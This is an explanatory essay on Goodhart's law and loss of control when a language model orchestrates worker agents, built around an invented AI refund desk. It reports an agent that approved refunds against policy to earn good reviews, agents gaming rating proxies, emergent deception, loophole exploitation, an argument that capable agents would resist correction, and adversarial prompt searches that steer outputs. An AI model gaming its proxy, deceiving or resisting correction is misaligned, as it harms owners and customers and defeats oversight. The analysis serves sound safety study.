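# Goodhart's law and loss of control when a language model directs a multi-agent system

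## What a language-model controller does, and two ways to lose control

A multi-agent system is a group of software or physical agents that act in a shared environment. In many recent systems, each agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, combined with ordinary software that lets it call tools, run code and keep notes. The controller, which many papers call the orchestrator, decides which agent does what and when the work is finished. The agents that carry out its assignments are called workers.

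A controller can be a fixed program, a person or another language model. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, lists the design with one central orchestrator among the most widely used. Whether handing these decisions to a language model makes the whole system harder to predict or harder to limit depends partly on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises it.

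### A refund desk, step by step

Suppose an online shop hands its refund desk to a language model. This model, the controller, directs ten other language models as workers: some look up orders, some read the refund policy, some inspect photographs of damaged goods, some write to customers, and one can send money. The owner wants the desk to pay deserved refunds quickly and refuse the rest. Nobody can check thousands of messages a day for fairness, so the owner judges the controller by customers' ratings. Those ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The ratings and the written refund policy together make up the specification, which is what the owner has told the system to achieve and to avoid.

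The desk is invented, but companies already sell its parts. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), a product announcement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes customer-service agents that process refunds with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers additions to the same product. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* includes a refund agent as a specialist to which another agent can pass a conversation.

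A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The controller reads the message, the photo, and whatever the workers have already reported. It splits the job into pieces, such as confirming the order, checking the photo and finding the policy's clause on breakage. For each piece, it chooses a worker and writes a new instruction in ordinary English. It then judges the reports, checking, for example, whether the photo shows the kettle that the shop sold. If that is still unclear, the controller repeats these steps, perhaps requesting a second photo. Otherwise it stops, and the desk pays or refuses.

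Published designs follow the same loop with small differences. *E³-Orch* (2026) treats the controller as a policy whose parameters can be trained to change how it delegates, and gives it a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. In *ODSA* (2026), the controller never attempts the problem itself. Only the controller keeps a record of the whole investigation, while each worker is a fresh call to the same model and receives only the problem and its own assignment.

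Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that workers under a central controller generally cannot see the full task, so if the controller splits the task badly or chooses the wrong worker, it damages everything downstream. For example, if the controller tells the payments worker to refund order 4417 in full, that worker cannot notice that the photo showed somebody else's kettle.

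### What changes when the policy is a language model

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and Ω the orchestration policy. At the refund desk, A contains the controller and its ten workers, and E contains the order database, the payment system and the customers. C is a star: each worker exchanges messages with the controller and with no other worker. Ω settles how the controller combines the workers' reports, whether it can overrule them, what it remembers from one round to the next, and when it stops.

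Each agent chooses its next action based on its history, the record of what it has done and observed. Agent i at step t takes the action α(i,t) = π(h(i,t)), where h is the history and π is the agent's decision rule. The environment returns an observation, and both the action and the observation become part of the history. So an odd instruction early in a case stays in the record that the controller reads at every later step, and a small difference at the start can grow.

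With fixed code, Ω is a program that anyone can read. For example, it pays the customer if the order cost less than $30 and the customer attached a photo, and otherwise passes the case to a person. The program has a finite number of branches, and the same input always takes the same branch, so the routing is predictable. The workers may still be erratic, and as Reid and colleagues note, errors can cascade through fixed pipelines too.

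If a language model replaces that program, A, E and C can stay the same, but the written routing rules are gone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a model as orchestrator for open-ended jobs, where nobody can list the subtasks at design time, because the model divides the work as it goes. This flexibility also creates a difficulty, because Ω is now a probability distribution over every instruction the model could write, given everything it has read so far. Reid and colleagues write that language-model agents in general can act differently under identical conditions because of random sampling, that a change of phrasing or spelling can alter their performance dramatically, and that they may lose track of earlier instructions in long interactions. For example, the controller could treat two customers with the same cracked kettle differently because one of them misspelled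 "kettle".

### Goodhart's law at the desk

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how heavy the tails are in the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

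Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four mechanisms. At the refund desk they look like this:

- Regressional: if the controller keeps whichever styles of reply earned the best ratings, it partly keeps styles that happened to meet customers in a good mood.
- Extremal: ratings may track fair treatment while they hover around four stars, but a desk that averages 4.99 has probably got there by paying everyone.
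- Causal: the controller starts asking for ratings only after a refund has gone through, which lifts the score and leaves the treatment of customers as it was.
- Adversarial: customers discover that the threat of a one-star review brings money, and they begin to threaten.

A forum post criticizing the scheme, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use as a category, and doubts that the original law was about the regressional kind. The refund desk example partly supports the first objection. Asking only the happy customers for ratings is a causal failure if we treat the shop as a single actor. If we treat the owner and the controller as separate parties, it is also adversarial, because Manheim and Garrabrant's category includes any agent that games an incentive somebody else has set. Since a controller is such an agent, the labels are more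 useful for describing mechanisms than for sorting incidents.

The extremal kind matters most for prediction. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call it harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the range where anyone has seen the proxy work. A desk run on ratings could do well for months and then suddenly fail.

Ten workers can also jointly push the system past the point where the measure still works, even when none of them pushes it far enough to do harm alone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) calls this accidental steering. For example, if each worker may add a $10 goodwill credit, one credit soothes a customer, but a customer who gets six for the same complaint learns to complain again.

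Something like the refund desk's failure may already have happened. Amla (2026), in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, mentions a customer-service agent that had recently begun to approve refunds against company policy. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, retells what looks like the same case from a CNBC report. In that account, a customer who got a refund left a good review, and the agent, which was optimising for good reviews, kept approving refunds for weeks. This second-hand anecdote is weak evidence, though the mechanism is what we would expect from the theory.

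### Hard to predict, or without a bound

People use "loss of control" for two things, either of which can occur without the other. A system's behaviour may be hard to predict, meaning that nobody can forecast it narrowly from the system's set-up. Or it may have no bound, meaning that nobody can guarantee a limit on the worst the system can do, whatever the controller decides. A bound is a statement about the system's reachable set, which is all the states it can get to from a given start.

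A refund desk can be unpredictable but bounded. Its payment software, which no model can alter, might stop paying once the day's refunds reach $2,000, while its controller pays one customer and refuses the next on identical facts. Nobody can predict in the morning who will have money by noon, but the owner knows that the desk can pay out at most $2,000 that day. The cap limits only refunds, so it does not stop the desk from insulting customers or leaking their addresses.

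*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for research tasks, works this way. At each decision point, its controller chooses whether to send out workers, wait for reports or finish, while limits on concurrency, dispatch rounds and running time bound the work on each subtask. Fortune (2026) describes a similar approach in finance, a settlement framework named ARS. It holds an agent's service fee in escrow until someone verifies delivery, requires providers to post collateral before they handle a user's funds, and can add an underwriter who reimburses the user if something goes wrong. Escrow and collateral work without a forecast of what the agent will do, while an underwriter needs to forecast only average losses to set a premium. Underwriting shifts the loss to someone else without reducing it.

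Without the cap, a controller that had come to approve every request for whatever sum the customer named would be perfectly predictable, but only the shop's bank balance would limit the loss. A one-line program that approves everything would be just as predictable and just as ruinous, so the missing limit is not specific to language models.

Predictability also depends on what one is forecasting. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and architecture and fitted a regression to the results. In cross-validation it explained about 37% of the variation in performance, so its estimate of how well a system would perform could be well off, yet it picked the best architecture for 87% of the task configurations held out from the fit. Neither figure measures how bad the worst single run could be, which an owner with an open payment system would want to know.

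Better forecasting may never be able to replace bounds. Manheim uses a theorem by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby to argue that control will be imperfect if a system is more complex than the model used to control it. A refund desk includes its customers, who are more complicated than anyone's model of them. The argument applies to human managers too.

### Predictable, bounded and still wrong

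A third problem is easy to confuse with loss of control. If the $2,000 cap stays in place and the controller reliably pays whoever threatens a bad review, the owner can forecast what it will do and knows the worst case. But the desk still fails at its job every day, because it pursues the rating, which is not the goal.

Goodhart's law produces this outcome directly. *StoreBench* (2026), a test shop for AI agents, gives an exact example. Its developers audited 756 trials and searched their own code for exploits. They found and fixed flaws, including a scoring rule that gave the best score for refunding 80 cents on the dollar. An agent that optimised that score would routinely short-change customers. The proxy alone determines whether an agent underpays, as this one would, or overpays, like the imagined desk.

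An instruction can influence an agent in the same way a score does. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), refund agents in the control condition get an internal note to resolve requests accurately and according to policy. Elsewhere in the experiment, the note says that refunds to a customer's card count against the agent's record. Someone who has read the note can guess how the agent will tend to handle a request, but the customer hasn't read it.

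Not every consistent error comes from a proxy. Anthropic put one model, Seymour, in charge of another that ran a small shop, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled. A target for discounts may have led the models to be generous with refunds instead. It could equally be that Seymour tends to approve requests, whether or not anything is being measured.

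### What to compare it with

A refund desk run by a language model may look alarming until one asks what else could run it.

Fixed code is the most predictable alternative, but it is the worst at handling cases nobody foresaw. Goodhart's law also applies to it. If the code pays for any photo of a crack, customers will send such photos to get the money. A human manager can handle unusual cases, but people also chase ratings. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate their taxonomy with teachers who alter grades and with the (possibly legendary) Indians who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Mixed arrangements also exist, and *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) favours central planning where humans stay involved, because it makes the flow of data between subtasks explicit.

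The desk could also do without a controller. One agent could handle each case from start to finish. This is an essential baseline because, as Reid and colleagues say, every multi-agent system inherits the failures of single agents. If a single agent also pays whoever threatens it, the controller is not the cause. Several agents could also share the work as equals, either working separately and having their answers joined at the end, or talking to one another until they agree.

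Kim and colleagues compared most of these arrangements, giving each the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They tested a single agent, independent agents, a central controller, a network of peers, and a hybrid of controller and peers. Compared with the single agent, the central controller raised success by 80.8% on financial analysis but lowered it by 50.3% on a planning task set in the game Minecraft. On the planning task, success fell less with the network of peers than with the controller, and more with the independent agents. Results for controllers on one kind of task may therefore not hold for another. None of the five arrangements has a human manager, so comparing controllers with people requires other evidence.

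Mathematical theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. Controlled experiments can show what difference the controller makes when everything else stays the same, and training reports can show how optimisation changed a particular model. Records of systems in use can show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory, but seldom how often. Tests of fixed limits can show whether the limits hold against the ways of breaking them that the testers thought to try.

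## Theory: why a controller's measure of success can mislead it

Suppose the controller at the refund desk drafts several plans for a difficult case and carries out the one that it expects to earn the best rating. Each plan has a true value to the owner, G (the goal), and a score, M (the proxy). The gap between them is the error, ξ, so

M = G + ξ

El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply this model to anything people choose by a measure, including research papers and the weights of a neural network. The controller sees only the measure M, not the goal G. Optimising in this model means keeping the plans that score high on M and dropping the rest. The key question is how G changes as this selection becomes stricter.

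### The best of 100 plans

Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan picked at random is then worth 0 on average, and the correlation between score and value is 0.71.

M is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, G and ξ, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.414. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best-scoring of 100 plans has an average M of about 2.51 × 1.414 ≈ 3.55. G and ξ have the same distribution and are weighted equally in M, so for the winning plan G averages half of that score, about 1.77.

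So the controller gets half the value that the score indicated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth. The chosen plan is still much better than a random one, and choosing from more plans helps further. The highest-scoring of 10,000 plans has M ≈ 5.45 and G ≈ 2.72. A controller that could see G would have found a plan with G ≈ 2.51 among the first 100.

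Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. Among the very top plans, the correlation between score and value falls towards zero, but the value of the chosen plan keeps growing. They prove this for normal goals and errors even when the two are correlated:

average G among plans with M > m ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the factor is one half, as above. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b. If b is larger, the factor can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it would be −0.25, so each extra point of score would reduce value by a quarter of a point. But a proxy with such a large and contrary error would also correlate negatively with the goal in ordinary records, and the owner could notice this before giving it to a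 controller. That makes it less dangerous than a proxy that looks good in ordinary records.

### What a heavy tail does

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If the error in a plan's score has a heavier tail than the plan's true value, a very high score probably comes from a very large error, and the plan may be only average.

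The effect appears in the example above if one plan in 1,000 has a flaw that adds from 0 to 1,000 points to its score and nothing to its value. The plan might trigger a bug that records the same rating many times. When a flawed plan is among the drafts, it nearly always scores highest, but its value averages 0, like that of a random plan.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Value of chosen plan, no flaws | Value of chosen plan, with flaws |
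|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | about 0 |

Up to 100 plans, more choice helps. At 10,000, the controller might as well pick at random. An owner who tested the proxy on 100 plans would have a 90% chance of meeting no flawed plan at all, and would measure a correlation of around 0.71. (A flaw with a maximum of 1,000 points is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since a heavy tail has no end, but over this range it acts like one.)

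Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out where the goal ends up if it has an upper limit and the error is independent of it:

- With a normal error, the value of the chosen candidate rises towards the maximum.
- With a Laplace error, whose tail thins out exponentially, the value rises to a plateau and stays there.
- With a heavy-tailed error, the value sinks back to that of a random candidate, even if it rose at first.

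They also ran simulations with up to 512 candidates. The four heaviest-tailed errors they tried produced a peak and then a fall at every level of correlation between proxy and goal. A stronger correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. The lightest of their heavy-tailed errors showed no fall because its fall occurs beyond 512 candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy remains excellent no matter how strongly one selects for it.

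Researchers name these outcomes differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the heavy-tailed case "strong", but Majka and El-Mhamdi use that word only when the goal falls to its minimum, so by their definitions a return to the average is "weak".

Selecting by score can push the goal below its average only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. Strict selection then favours terrible plans, because they have the best chance of an enormous score, and the average value falls without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal falls to zero, its lower bound. It falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. Gui and colleagues show that such failures can occur without a heavy tail. If errors are normally distributed but vary most among bad candidates, choosing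 by score can be worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. A refund desk could have this problem if honest plans earn about the ratings they deserve, while manipulative plans earn anything from one star to a large number of five-star ratings.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a bounded goal and a power-law error, selecting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is roughly the top half. Picking the best of 100 plans is about the same as selecting the top 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995 to be safe.

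El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails often come from feedback loops, in which a system changes the people it serves. They simulated a recommender whose measure underestimated how quickly users get attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the goal. Yet the setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the highest score of any setting was 56,539. This is a single toy simulation, and they do not present it as compelling evidence. But a refund desk also changes its customers, because they learn what gets them money.

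### A hundred workers with the same mistake

A controller with many workers could have each of them score every plan, then average the scores. If each worker's error has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 workers' scores has an error variance of 0.01.

The workers may have a mistake in common, however. They may all be judging by expected ratings, or they may be copies of one model, as in ODSA. Each worker's error then consists of a shared part s and an individual part e. If both have a variance of 1, then for n = 100 workers

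variance of the average error = Var(s) + Var(e)/n = 1 + 1/100 = 1.01

Ten workers would already have brought it down to 1.10, so the other ninety achieve very little.

When the controller chooses the plan with the highest average score out of 100, the shared error reduces that plan's value to the owner from 2.51/√1.01 ≈ 2.50 to 2.51/√2.01 ≈ 1.77. Without the shared error, the controller would do nearly as well as if it could see the goal. Even the scores of a single worker would lead to a plan worth about 1.77 if that worker didn't have the shared error.

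Agreement among the workers makes this worse, because the controller can mistake it for accuracy. If the controller estimated its error from the spread of the workers' scores, it would calculate a standard error of about 0.1, when the true standard error is about 1.

An error that all the workers share does harm only if it differs from plan to plan. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which ranks everything correctly. If all the workers overrate every plan by two stars, the controller still picks the right one, but if they all overrate only the generous plans, it doesn't. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several different proxies, which should help to the extent that their errors differ. At the refund desk, having a person audit a few cases would probably help more than adding another hundred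 workers.

### Five ways for agents to fail together

Manheim describes five failure modes for groups of agents that optimise imperfect measures. The toy models behind them assume that the agents do not explicitly coordinate and know nothing about one another beforehand. A central controller changes this, so some of the failures might disappear.

A controller should help most with accidental steering, which the goodwill credits illustrated earlier. In Manheim's model of group over-optimisation, the proxy matches the goal up to a threshold, beyond which the relationship reverses. Suppose the threshold is 1 and ten agents each add 0.15 to the proxy. No agent comes near the threshold by itself. Six of them bring both the proxy and the goal to 0.90, and the seventh takes the proxy to 1.05. Read literally, Manheim's formula makes the goal equal to 1 minus the proxy above the threshold, so the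 goal drops to −0.05. When all ten have acted, the proxy is at 1.50 and the goal at −0.50. If the goal declined gradually from the threshold instead of dropping suddenly, it would end at 0.50, still well below the 0.90 that six agents achieved.

In a variant of this model, each agent sees only its own variable while the goal depends on the sum. Manheim mentions two pricing bots on Amazon that together raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Both bots were simple deterministic programs, so this kind of runaway behaviour does not require a language model.

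A controller can see the total and stop after six agents, but only if it knows where the threshold is and pursues the goal rather than the proxy. If the owner judges the controller by the proxy, it scores 0.90 with six agents and 1.50 with ten, so it sends all ten. The agents no longer overshoot out of ignorance, but the incentive to overshoot is as strong as before, and the controller can now push all ten the same way.

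Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals interfere with one another. In Manheim's model, agents bid for a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If ten agents with $10 each bid $1, each gets a tenth of the resource and has $9 left to make use of it. If they all bid $9, each still gets a tenth but has only $1 left. This is the failure a controller most clearly removes, because it can assign the shares itself.

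The other three modes involve an opponent, and a controller can make them worse. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent knows how the victim decides and exploits it, as Enron legally did in electricity markets whose pricing rules it knew. A customer who works out what the refund controller responds to can use the same trick on the whole desk. If ten workers decided separately by different rules, the customer would have to fool them one at a time.

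Input spoofing and filtering means planting false evidence or hiding true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from leaving any. The controller knows the world mostly through its workers' reports, so one false report can shape its instructions to the other nine workers. But it can also compare reports, which isolated workers cannot do, so the net effect could be helpful or harmful.

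In goal co-option, an opponent gains control of the system the agent runs on and changes the agent's reward, data or output. When one controller directs a multi-agent system, changing its instructions redirects all the agents it directs, but the owner also has a single component to guard most closely.

All this applies to a controller made of fixed code and largely to a human manager. A language model is probably more vulnerable than fixed code to the opponent's methods, because it reads whatever customers write and can be swayed by it.

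### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

If so much depends on the tail of the error, the owner would want to know the tail before letting a controller compare thousands of plans. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know it for general-purpose AI, and that optimisation therefore needs a principled limit.

Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model never satisfies its training objective exactly, because the model and the data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. The objective is itself a proxy, since nobody can write down everything the developer wants. So there is always an error, M − G. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on the error's tail, which nobody can calculate without writing down G. The error can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out, which makes the harmful case a plausible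 default. They conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a margin, or restrict the model's capacity. They add that a capable agent beyond the breaking point would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any objective, and that the loss of control could then be irreversible.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people can't learn about G's tail because they can't write G down. A shopkeeper who can't define fairness in a formula can still read a case file and judge whether the customer was treated fairly. Enough of these judgments make a sample of G. Khalaf and colleagues use such samples in an algorithm called HedgeTune, which takes pairs of proxy and true scores and finds the number of candidates at which further selection stops helping.

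Gui and colleagues tested a similar idea, capping the number of answers compared. They used 13 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question and a record of which were correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than the average answer. The other six all involved writing code. For those six, they chose a cap using half of the data. On the other half, the cap raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with using all 32.

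So people can sometimes find the breaking point, but only within the range they have tested. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, the results of choosing the best of n differ by at most n × δ of the full range of values. A flaw confined to the top ten-thousandth of scores can shift the average result of a best-of-32 test by at most about 0.3% of the range, which hardly anyone would notice. A controller that compares 10,000 plans will encounter the flaw more often than not. This supports setting a limit at the edge of what the owner has checked, without assuming that the harmful case is the default.

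It is unclear whether the effect is the default. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that it occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of proxy and goal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined two reward models for language and found score distributions consistent with light tails, though they think the errors are probably not independent of the goal. None of these studies examines a controller that runs a long job through workers, where feedback loops have time to develop.

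Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limits. They consider an agent that perfectly maximises a proxy which scores only outcomes, and ask how much information about the designer's real preferences the proxy must contain to be safe. Their answer has the form

bits needed ≥ D / p

where D grows with the gap between the performance the designer requires and what an agent with an unrelated objective would deliver. The quantity p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. It appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be out of reach, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

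How prohibitive this bound is depends on the numbers. If the required performance is 0.5, an unrelated objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger cases, where describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous.

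They also prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some limit on optimising it that let the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem does not identify that limit, so it supports Maier and colleagues' conclusion but does not help anyone apply it.

One practical way to limit a controller already in use is to cap the number of plans it may compare. If one in a million of the plans it generates would be disastrous, choosing among 100 cannot raise the chance of disaster above 100 in a million, however the plans are scored. The cap limits how often disasters happen, but not how severe they are. The bound also holds only if nobody is feeding the controller inputs designed to make bad plans more common, and Manheim warns that limiting optimisation is no defence against agents that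 exploit others.

### A controller that can guess what the owner meant

One objection is that a language model does not simply maximise a number. If the owner asks for good ratings, the model can infer that it must not bribe customers, even though nobody said so. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the owner need not supply all the bits, because the model has already learned a great deal about human preferences from its training text. In terms of M = G + ξ, the model, unlike fixed code, can discard some of the worst plans before it compares any scores, as human managers do all the time.

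The other half of the reply also has some merit. A controller that writes one plan and carries it out is not selecting among plans, so the calculation for the best of 100 does not apply to it. But its training did select among habits, and Maier and colleagues are worried about training.

The reply holds only if the model acts on what it infers. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that six models from four families all internally represented a message sender's goal, even when it was unstated. But when the sender wanted recognition, the default response respected that wish only about 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The failure appeared in three of the six models, so it is not inevitable. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes a similar gap between knowledge and action. Understanding an instruction well can also help a model get around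 it, as the title of *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) suggests.

Choosing among drafts by expected rating can also favor ones that break the inferred constraint. Suppose each of 100 drafts respects the constraint with probability q, independently of the others, and that breaking it always raises the expected rating. The controller then chooses an acceptable plan only if all 100 drafts respect the constraint, which has probability q¹⁰⁰. That probability is practically zero at q = 0.65 and 37% at q = 0.99. Reaching 99% requires a q of about 0.9999. Real cases are milder because breaking a constraint doesn't always raise the rating, but the more drafts a controller compares, the more reliably each one has to respect the constraint.

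The controller would choose better if it first used the same good sense to reject bad drafts. But if the same model writes and checks the drafts, any misreading of the owner's wishes affects both steps, and repeated checks will not average it out. Better instructions may not fix the checker either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of work on a language model that judged other models' output. Rewriting the content of the judge's instructions did not improve it in rounds two to five, and the only gain came from constraining the order of its output. The paper recommends keeping such judges but basing the final decision on deterministic checks.

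The controller can also ask the owner. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) proposes measuring how much missing detail this recovers by deleting parts of a complete request, letting the assistant question a simulated user who may run out of patience, and comparing the result with the original. Asking works for wishes the owner already has and could state. But a controller that searches hard will also find plans the owner has never considered, and the model then has to guess correctly what the owner would want in cases its training text may hardly cover.

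Finally, the habit of respecting unstated wishes has to persist through further training on the score, and experiments on reward hacking can measure whether it does.

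## Theory: when a system run by a language model can be steered or bounded

An owner who knows where a proxy breaks down still has to keep the controller from going past that point. The owner can try to steer the controller with instructions, or can set limits that hold whatever it does. Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, treats both as questions about which states a system can reach.

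### Where a prompt can take a model

Think of a conversation with a language model as a system whose state is the text so far. An input, usually a prompt, moves the system to a new state. A readout measures something about that state, such as the length of the reply or the refund it approves. The reachable set contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given start:

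R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U lead from x₀ to y at step t}

A system is controllable on a set of outputs if it can be steered to every one of them from any starting state. Suppose the owner of the refund desk wants to be able to make the controller approve any refund from $0 to $100. If a customer opens with an angry message, and no instruction from the owner can then bring the refund below $40, the controller is not controllable on that range.

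The reachable set depends on U, the set of allowed inputs. The owner wants a large reachable set for their own instructions and a small one for customers' messages, but the controller receives both as text.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of controllability for chatbots. A language model picks each next word at random, so almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing. The paper therefore counts a chatbot as controllable only if it can almost certainly be steered to any chosen state. Under its assumptions about training, it concludes that a chatbot is controllable within the space of meaningful sentences, which implies that a skilled adversary could also steer it anywhere in that space. It adds that a designer can change how the bot picks words so that it avoids chosen states, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

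In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how much short prompts can control a model's output. For passages from Wikipedia, they searched automatically for prompts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make the model output a chosen token next. With three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, they could produce the token that actually came next in the passage at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens with the highest predicted probability at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely outputs into the most likely. The experiment tested control over a single token, which is much simpler than a refund decision, but it shows that an output that is very rare in ordinary use can still be easy to produce for somebody who searches for the right prompt.

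### What ordinary requests achieve

Owners mostly write plain requests. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a way to estimate what such requests can do, without any knowledge of the model's insides. They fix an opening, draw a request at random, run the conversation and record the measurement. They divide the possible measurements into N bins and ignore any bin whose probability is below a threshold p. To be confident at level 1 − δ that every other bin has turned up, they need this many conversations:

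m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten bins, a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, this requires 528 conversations. The method then repeats the procedure from many openings and keeps the outputs that appear in every estimated reachable set. This intersection estimates which outputs the model can reach from nearly all openings, for example 90% of them.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored the results. If a story missed the target, the next message gave the model its score and the score the user had requested. Without worked examples, no model became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot the target rather than settle on it.

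Other tasks gave very different results. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of one to ten characters on request, but it had trouble with formality. Image generators did poorly at placing an object in a given part of the picture. Cheng and colleagues conclude that current models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence on text. The language models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and control improved with size, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. The 14-billion-parameter model missed its formality targets by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing, but few people could write a story that scores 0.3 on somebody else's formality scale either. The more lasting finding is that success at one task gives an owner little evidence about the next. Cheng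 and colleagues say that their guarantees do not transfer to a new set of openings, requests or measurements.

The guarantees also do not cover the worst case. An owner could use two bins, "safe" and "unsafe", and lower the threshold to one in a million, which would take about 3.7 million conversations. Even then, the estimate would apply only to requests drawn from the distribution the owner sampled. A customer who wants an undeserved refund chooses messages deliberately, and Bhargava and colleagues' search shows how much difference that can make.

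### A model that steers other models

In these experiments, people or their software steer a model. At the refund desk, the owner steers the controller, and the controller steers ten workers. If the workers hear only from the controller, the owner can get them to do something only by getting the controller to write an instruction that makes them do it. For example, if the owner cannot get the controller to write a firm refusal, the workers will not send one.

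Errors can add up when a controller interprets the owner's wishes and a worker carries out the controller's instructions. Suppose the controller understands the owner correctly in 90% of cases and a worker carries out an instruction correctly 90% of the time. The desk then does what the owner intended in 81% of cases. If the controller recognises every botched job and has it redone once, the workers' success rate rises to 99% and the total to about 89%. More checks of this kind can't raise the total above 90%, because they don't correct the controller's own misreadings. These figures are invented, and none of the studies above measured such a chain. Cheng and colleagues saw overshooting, which is a reason to doubt that a controller's corrections would always help.

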